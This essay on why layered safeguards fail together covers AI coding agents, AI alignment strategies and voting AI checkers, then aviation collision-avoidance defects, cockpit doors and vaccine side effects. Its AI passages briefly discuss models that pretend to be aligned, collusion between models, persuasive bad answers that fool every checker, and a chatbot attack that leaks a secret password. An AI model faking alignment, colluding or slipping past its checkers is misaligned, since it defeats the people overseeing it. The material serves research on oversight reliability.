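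Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, explain why programs developed separately do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, and all developers are more likely to get those wrong. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, two programs fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 demands. This is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

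AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and accepted 48 of the 69 resulting programs. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

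Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program that caused more than half of all individual failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, most of them small or older, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when the same model wrote all three. Using different programming languages or prompts helped much less than using different models. Even the best pairing of models was no more reliable than the strongest model alone, so a developer may do better to use the best available program than to let weaker ones outvote it.

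### Layers of protection for AI

Many AI developers accept that no single technique will make a model safe and plan to use several at once. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail independently. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing have a one in 10 billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent, but a 10% chance if they always fail together. The actual probability could easily lie between these extremes. If a single condition with a 1% chance of arising would defeat all ten, the risk is at least 1%, and adding more techniques that the same condition defeats would not bring it below that.

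Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for keeping a model aligned with its developers' intentions. For each technique they asked which of seven conditions could make it fail. The three that fit most easily into current practice are training on people's ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

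- The model's abilities become very great or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises from it in a dangerous way.

The last condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but Dung and Mai doubt that companies would accept its lower performance. They see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. This may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. The other is representation engineering, in which developers find and change a model's internal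 activity linked to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a judge and is less vulnerable to collusion between models.

The two researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and call the analysis exploratory. A technique that could fail under some condition may still usually work under it, and nobody knows how likely the conditions are. The comparison therefore cannot supply a value for β, but it gives developers a reason to prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a slightly more reliable one that fails when the others do.

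Checkers that vote on a model's answers raise a similar problem. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes that several AI checkers examine each answer separately. If too few approve, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again. In one test, a customer service chatbot revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 answers to a particular attack. When four of six checkers had to approve each answer, 32 of 1,000 accepted answers revealed it. False activations did little harm, because the model only had to try again after a wrong rejection.

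Watts and Sokol prove that adding checkers can make the failure rate as low as anyone likes, if the approval threshold is set properly. The proof requires that the answer most likely to be approved is safe. Checkers can vote independently on any given answer and still tend to be fooled by the same answers, just as separately written programs fail on the same hard demands.

Suppose 79.9% of a model's answers are good, and each checker approves them 90% of the time. Another 20% are obviously bad, and each checker approves them 20% of the time. The last 0.1% are bad but so persuasive that each checker approves them 99% of the time. The table shows what happens if every checker must approve an answer.

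| Checkers | Share of accepted answers that are bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 13% |

Ten checkers remove nearly all the obvious failures. With fifty, almost every good answer gets at least one rejection, so persuasive bad answers make up more of those that every checker approves. If only 80% of the checkers had to approve, the share of bad answers among those approved would level off near 1 in 800 as more checkers were added.

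In the password test, Watts and Sokol predicted a failure rate of 2.2% by treating all bad answers as equally likely to win approval, and 4.2% by giving each sampled answer its own approval rate. The observed rate was 3.2%. The choice of method matters much more for extreme claims. A failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as using no checkers by the first method, and about 160 times as much by the second. Neither method can account for a persuasive bad answer that never appeared in the sample of 50, and Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can rule out such an answer when the number of possible answers is so large.

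### Measuring dependence when joint failures are rare

Single failures are much more common than joint ones, and each is evidence about β. If one protection fails 60 times and the other works every time, the rule of three puts β below 5% with 95% confidence. At one failure in 1,000 demands, seeing 60 failures takes about 60,000 demands. But 60,000 demands without a joint failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the pair fails less than once in 20,000 demands, so recording the two protections separately saves no time in this case.

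Littlewood and colleagues found that the separate records can help, but not reliably. In one of their examples, the first protection fails 10 times in 10,000 demands and the second fails 5 times, but they never fail together. From the lack of joint failures alone, an assessor who started with no preference among the possible joint failure rates would be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.9 in 10,000. Using the separate failures as well lowers this limit to 1.8 in 10,000. With another common prior, the separate failures make no difference. If the protections were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be only 10 × 5/10,000 = 0.005, so seeing none is very weak evidence of independence.

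Pooling records from many similar systems provides far more failures to study than one pair of valves ever would. Hauge and colleagues could use 795 dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or an emergency. The assessor then has to argue that the pair being assessed resembles those in the records. Hauge and colleagues offer checklists for this, which cover shared design, surroundings and maintenance.

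Harder tests also produce more failures to compare. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20 of the same tests, they would share about two failures by chance if they failed independently. Eight shared failures would be about five standard deviations too many by the formula Nogueira and colleagues use. They found stronger correlation on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, so an estimate of β from ordinary tests may be too low for an emergency.

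To find out whether the hazard itself disables the safeguard, investigators can check whether the safeguard was working during each past near miss. If it was working during every one of 300 near misses, they can be 95% confident that it is out of action in fewer than 1% of such events. They can also cut off a shared power supply in a test, or silence a transponder in a simulation, and see what else stops working. These tests show what else a known cause disables, but they only cover causes that someone has thought of.

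Some decisions do not require a good estimate of β. In the earlier example, three devices with a two-out-of-three vote allow about half as many accidents as one device, even if half of all failures are shared. A designer with only a rough idea of β can therefore choose the three devices, but has no basis for promising the 1.08 accidents per million years in the table.

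## Whether a safeguard's own harms can be found in advance

The three devices would themselves cause half of those 1.08 accidents, and that half covers only false activations. If the devices could also do harm in ways the designer had not foreseen, the true figure would be higher by an amount nobody could calculate. Every estimate of net gain omits such unforeseen harms. People who rely on these estimates expect the omitted harms to be small, while Perrow expected them to grow with every safeguard. TCAS, the equipment that implements ACAS, is a good test because one of its defects contributed to a collision and analysts documented it unusually well.

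### The reversal that did not come

Version 7 of TCAS II added a feature to protect a pilot who follows its instructions from one who does not. If one pilot was told to climb and the other to descend, but the first descended anyway, the equipment could reverse both instructions so that the second pilot would climb out of the way. Earlier versions could reverse an instruction only when the other aircraft had no TCAS.

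The designers restricted reversals because pilots might stop trusting a system that kept changing its advice. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, lists the conditions, one of which was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Two aircraft descending together at the same height would never meet that condition. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar's *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* explains that each unit also calculated as if its own pilot were complying, so it could go on predicting that the original instructions would work. A reversal could therefore come late or not at all in the situation it was added for.

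Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*, explains how this defect got through testing. In an early form of version 7, reversals reduced the distance between aircraft more often than they increased it. A revision gave much better results, and in 1997, with little time or money left, the developers accepted it. For encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, the detailed analysis covered only cases in which both pilots obeyed, so it could not have found a defect that appears when one disobeys. Testers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory raised concerns about the reversals in December 1999, too late to change version 7. The United States then closed its TCAS programme office and stopped monitoring the system nationally.

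European analysts kept going. They began a monitoring project in January 2000, and by April they had described the defect from simulations.

The first known accident came nine months later, near the Japanese city of Yaizu. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The crew obeyed him, although their TCAS was instructing them to climb. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending as its own TCAS instructed. The pilots saw each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

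On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and his telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS issued one to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The two units then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb faster and the Boeing to descend faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

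If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed, so the accident was an induced collision by the definition used for ACAS. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the BFU confirmed that TCAS would also have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed it. The simulations also covered a modified version of the software, which its developers had completed before the accident. That version would have issued a reversal, and the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision by following the new instruction.

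The investigators did not list the missing reversal among the causes. They blamed the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev crew's choice, the staffing in Zurich and contradictory rules about TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual, for example, treated controllers' instructions as the most important protection against a collision. Nobody could have found that problem by testing the equipment alone.

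Between 2001 and 2005, monitoring in Europe found eight cases of the defect besides the two accidents, and EUROCONTROL considered that only chance had prevented a collision in each of the eight. Zeitlin and colleagues report that such cases appeared wherever anyone ran a programme to detect them, regardless of airline, altitude or region.

### How large the risk was

The first estimate of the defect's frequency was 4.7 events per million flight hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 17. It was based on two events in 14 months of flights by one airline, which EUROCONTROL (2010) identified in a presentation as British Airways.

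Analysts then estimated how many events would end in a collision. In the recorded cases, the aircraft had missed each other by an average of 223 feet vertically and 4,860 feet horizontally. The analysts drew a rectangle with these dimensions and assumed that the aircraft were equally likely to pass each other anywhere inside it. The zone that counts as a near mid-air collision takes up 4.6% of that rectangle. At the usual rate of one real collision in every ten near mid-air collisions, the defect would cause 22 collisions per billion flight hours. A second defect, in which pilots misunderstood an instruction, brought the total to 27 per billion, or 2.7 per 100 million.

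Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling*, found a mistake in this estimate. If miss distances are spread evenly over a rectangle, their average lies in the middle, so the rectangle should have been twice as tall and twice as wide. Correcting this cuts the estimated risk to a quarter. American radar recordings also contained fewer very close passes than an even spread implies, which roughly halves the estimated risk again. The researchers concluded that the original estimate was at least eight times too high. But their recordings covered close encounters in general, and they accepted that the defect might bring aircraft closer together vertically than usual.

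EUROCONTROL's 2010 study added 3.4 million flight hours of newer recordings, which contained two more examples of each defect. This lowered the estimate for both defects to 9.8 collisions per billion hours. The true rate may have fallen as pilots learned about the problem, but EUROCONTROL thought analysts might also have been searching less hard for examples.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2006 study by Raynaud and Arino, which estimated the total remaining risk at cruising altitudes to be about 0.3 collisions per billion hours. The table converts the main estimates to the same unit.

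| Estimate for Europe | Collisions per billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| All altitudes, without ACAS | 30 |
| All altitudes, everything that remains with ACAS (2006 simulation) | 6 |
| Cruising altitudes, everything that remains with ACAS (2006 simulation) | 0.3 |
| The two defects, first estimate | 27 |
| The two defects, revised estimate | 9.8 |
| The two defects, revised and divided by eight | 1.2 |
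| The reversal defect, simulated risk that a repair would remove | up to 0.5 |

Altitude explains part of the difference. The figure of 0.3 excludes the lower airspace, where most of the risk is, and including it raises the total to 6. But two defects cannot cause 27 collisions, or even 9.8, if all causes together account for 6. Causing 27 would also have cancelled nearly all the benefit of ACAS. Kuchar and colleagues' correction removes the contradiction by dividing the estimates by eight, which lowers even the estimate of 27 to 3.4.

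The simulations may instead have underestimated the defect. When Zeitlin and colleagues simulated a pilot who ignored TCAS, the aircraft continued along the path the encounter model had given it, which only sometimes opposed the advice. At Yaizu and Überlingen, a controller's late instruction sent one aircraft the wrong way, and the model may have made this happen too seldom. The true rate was probably between 0.5 and 10 collisions per billion hours. That could well have exceeded the limit of one per billion hours for catastrophic equipment faults, but ACAS would still have prevented far more collisions than it caused.

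### Repairs with harms of their own

The second defect came from a fix to an older version of TCAS. That version used the spoken message "Reduce climb, reduce climb", which pilots sometimes took as an instruction to climb. Version 7 replaced it with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not specify a direction. Several European airlines found that pilots went the wrong way in nearly 5% of cases. EUROCONTROL describes an Airbus over France in 2003 whose crew should have slowed their climb from 3,300 to 1,000 feet per minute. They increased it to more than 6,000 and passed another Airbus with 300 feet of vertical separation.

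Version 7.1, which the American and European standards bodies published in 2008, uses the message "Level off, level off". It also checks whether the aircraft is following the instruction and allows a reversal when two aircraft are at the same height. Chludzinski looked for new harms in this version by running the same artificial encounters through the old and new software.

| Situation | Near collisions removed | Near collisions added |
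|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots obey it | 0 | 23 |

Because this was a stress test, the counts show the conditions in which the repair does harm but not how often those conditions arise in real traffic. An earlier draft included another change, meant to prevent a problem seen only in simulations. It made things worse when both pilots obeyed, and the developers removed it.

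Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that the new reversal rules would cause more near collisions than they prevented only if pilots obeyed TCAS more than about 99% of the time. In the 2009 recordings, however, pilots did not respond, or responded wrongly, to 14% of instructions to climb or descend at higher altitudes and 26% at lower ones. The new rules were therefore clearly worth adopting, and the analysts knew about their main side effect before any airline installed them.

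### Harms that somebody had already noticed

Boeing's engineers also considered the harm their software might do. They added MCAS, the automatic nose-down function, to the 737 MAX because its larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. They assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a mistaken activation within about four seconds, so they rated such an activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which certification rules allow about once in 100,000 flight hours. That is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure, so the permitted rate could be far too high if the assumption about pilots was wrong.

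The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Real crews had to work out what was wrong amid those alarms. On 28 October 2018, an Indonesian crew regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS was driving. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. A second crash, in Ethiopia less than five months after the first, killed 157 people.

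Locked cockpit doors are a harder case, because the harm and the benefit come from the same property. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required doors that hijackers could not break down. The designers realised that the pilots might fall unconscious, so they gave the cabin crew an emergency code. They also let a pilot block the code, in case a hijacker forced someone to reveal it. In November 2013, a captain with Mozambique's national airline locked out his first officer and crashed the aircraft, killing 33 people. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked out his captain and crashed in the French Alps, killing 150.

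Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before 2001, so the designers had a precedent for this danger. Even so, hijackings of this kind and murders by pilots are both too rare to count, so the precedent could not show whether the doors would save more lives than they took. Suppose that someone would have reached the controls in time if not for the doors, and that these 183 deaths are the only ones the doors caused in 23 years. That is about eight deaths a year. The doors would prevent as many deaths as they caused if they stopped one attack on the scale of 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, every 375 years. Most people would guess that the doors prevent more deaths than that. But passengers are now much more likely to fight hijackers, so some of those attacks might have failed without the doors.

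European regulators responded to the Germanwings crash by recommending that two people always be in the cockpit. This safeguard creates its own risk, because the cockpit door is opened more often and more people have access to the controls. The regulators relaxed the recommendation the following year and let airlines decide after assessing the risks.

The first sign of harm from RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, came from trials. Before the United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants on a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and health officials asked doctors to report cases.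 By July 1999 officials had enough reports to suspend vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

In all these cases, somebody had noticed the harm, or something close to it, before it led to the decisive accident or the withdrawal. That is encouraging for efforts to find harms in advance, but we would expect it from famous cases, because investigators search old files for warnings after a disaster and nobody does so for safeguards that turned out well.

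New drugs are a less selective sample. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved between 2001 and 2010. Because of new safety problems, 71 of them (32%) were withdrawn or received a serious warning or a public safety notice, but only three were withdrawn. Important harms often appeared after approval but seldom reversed the decision completely. The decision to use a safeguard against a very rare accident may be easier to reverse, because the benefit per use is so small that even a slight hidden harm could outweigh it.

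### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to include unknown mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation that an accident has a tiny probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

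Analysts usually report only P(X given A). If that number is extremely small, the second half of the formula can be much larger.

Suppose a safeguard prevents 90 accidents per billion hours, and analysts calculate that it will cause one in the same period. If they have made a serious mistake, it might cause 10,000.

| Chance of a serious mistake | Expected induced accidents per billion hours | Expected net gain? |
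|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | No |

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysts are wrong, that possibility accounts for more than 90% of the expected harm. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues used the retraction rate of scientific papers to argue that the chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument may often be one in 1,000 or more. The flaw can be in the theory, the model that applies it or the arithmetic. Their example is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers had treated one form of lithium in it as inert, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

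One reply is that an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If we discard a flawed proof that a device is safe, we are left with whatever we believed before, which may be that such devices seldom do harm. Ord and colleagues accept this, and their formula requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails. A person who assumes the worst for that estimate can make almost any safeguard look dangerous.

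Another objection is that mistakes can also hide benefits. If analysts have underestimated the base rate, the safeguard prevents more accidents than they think. This is a good reason to apply the formula to both sides of the comparison. But the two sides are not quite symmetrical, because a safeguard can prevent only the accidents that would have happened without it, while the number it could cause has no similar limit.

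Ord and colleagues suggest that a second argument with different premises would help. It would help much less if both arguments could share a flaw, as the favourable ACAS studies could.

Experience can lower the expected harm much faster. Suppose the safeguard in the row with a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake runs for a million hours without causing an accident. By the reliability engineers' simple bound, the possibility of a mistake now adds at most about 0.4 accidents per billion hours, instead of 10. A million hours is far too little to confirm the analysts' figure of one in a billion, but it is enough to make a disastrous mistake unlikely if those hours resemble later use.

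### How much use reveals a hidden harm

Staged introduction means giving a safeguard to a few users first, looking for harm, and then extending it to more. By the rule of three, if a harm occurs at a rate of h per use, 3/h uses are needed for a 95% chance of at least one case. The table shows this calculation for rotavirus vaccines and for EUROCONTROL's revised estimates for the reversal defect.

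| Harm | Rate | Exposure for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel obstruction from RotaShield | 1 in 10,000 infants | 30,000 infants |
| Bowel obstruction from later vaccines | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants | 60,000 to 300,000 infants |
| TCAS fails to reverse, with or without a collision | 1.2 per million flight hours | 2.5 million flight hours |
| TCAS fails to reverse and the aircraft collide | 7.2 per billion flight hours | 420 million flight hours |

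Trials of the two later rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each enrolled more than 60,000 infants to detect a harm as common as RotaShield's. About 34,000 infants received RotaTeq. At RotaShield's rate, three or four of them should have developed an obstruction soon after the first dose, but none did within six weeks of it. The trials were still too small to detect the lower risk shown in the table, which emerged in the data only after millions of children had received the vaccines.

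For TCAS, the two rows differ by a factor of about 170. Someone monitoring European traffic could expect to find a failed reversal in about nine weeks, but might wait 30 years for a collision. This shortcut depends on knowing what to look for, which the monitors had learned from the simulations.

Harms that also occur without the safeguard take much longer to detect. If an illness affects one person in 10,000 anyway and a vaccine adds one case per 100,000, a first case among vaccinated people does not show that the vaccine caused it. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, using a 5% one-sided test and a well-known background rate, investigators would need about 6 million vaccinated people, compared with 300,000 if the illness had no other cause. The number needed is roughly proportional to the background rate divided by the square of the added risk, so halving the added risk quadruples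 the number.

Each stage should not be much larger than the last. If a stage of 10,000 users passes without harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a next stage of 100,000 would harm about 30 people, but one of 20,000 would harm about six. Investigators can stop earlier if reports arrive quickly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its protective software to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. If it had started with one in every thousand of its customers' computers, the number would have been closer to 8,500.

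Some harms stay hidden until nearly everyone has the safeguard. Before the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave the two crews coordinated instructions, and only one crew followed them. If one aircraft in ten carries TCAS and aircraft meet at random, only one encounter in 100 involves two aircraft with the system. A trial would then need 100 times as much traffic to find the same number of these failures as it would if every aircraft had TCAS. Hijackers may also change their plans only when every aircraft has a locked cockpit door.

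Caution also has a cost, because people remain unprotected during the wait. Let B be the yearly net benefit of the safeguard if it has no serious hidden harm, H its yearly net harm if it does, and p the probability that it does. Testing first delays its introduction by T years. Introducing it immediately means that any hidden harm continues for D years before someone discovers and stops it. Testing first is better if

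p × H × D > (1 − p) × B × T

Suppose p is 5%, H is ten times B, and a test would take three years. If monitoring would discover the harm within a year, the expected harm from going ahead (the left side) is 0.5B and the expected harm from waiting (the right side) is 2.85B, so going ahead is better. If discovery would take ten years, the left side is 5B, so waiting is better. Good monitoring can therefore replace some of the testing, unless the harm is irreversible or appears only years later.

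The withdrawal of RotaShield shows how much the judgment of whether a safeguard is worth its harms depends on the base rate of the event it prevents. Rotavirus killed few children in the United States, but an estimated 440,000 a year worldwide, or about one in 300 births. If the vaccine had halved that death rate among vaccinated children, it would have saved about 17 lives per 10,000 children and caused one bowel obstruction, a large net gain even if every obstruction were fatal. Nobody had established that it worked that well in the poorest countries, and after the American withdrawal there was little chance of finding out. Results from trials of its successors did not appear until 2006.

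There was a better case for installing the TCAS repair quickly, since its main side effect was small and already known. The European Union gave airlines until December 2015 to install version 7.1 in existing aircraft, seven and a half years after it was published. If every aircraft had waited until the deadline, the two defects would have caused about one collision in that time, according to EUROCONTROL's revised estimate. After Kuchar and colleagues' correction, the chance of a collision would still have been about one in eight.
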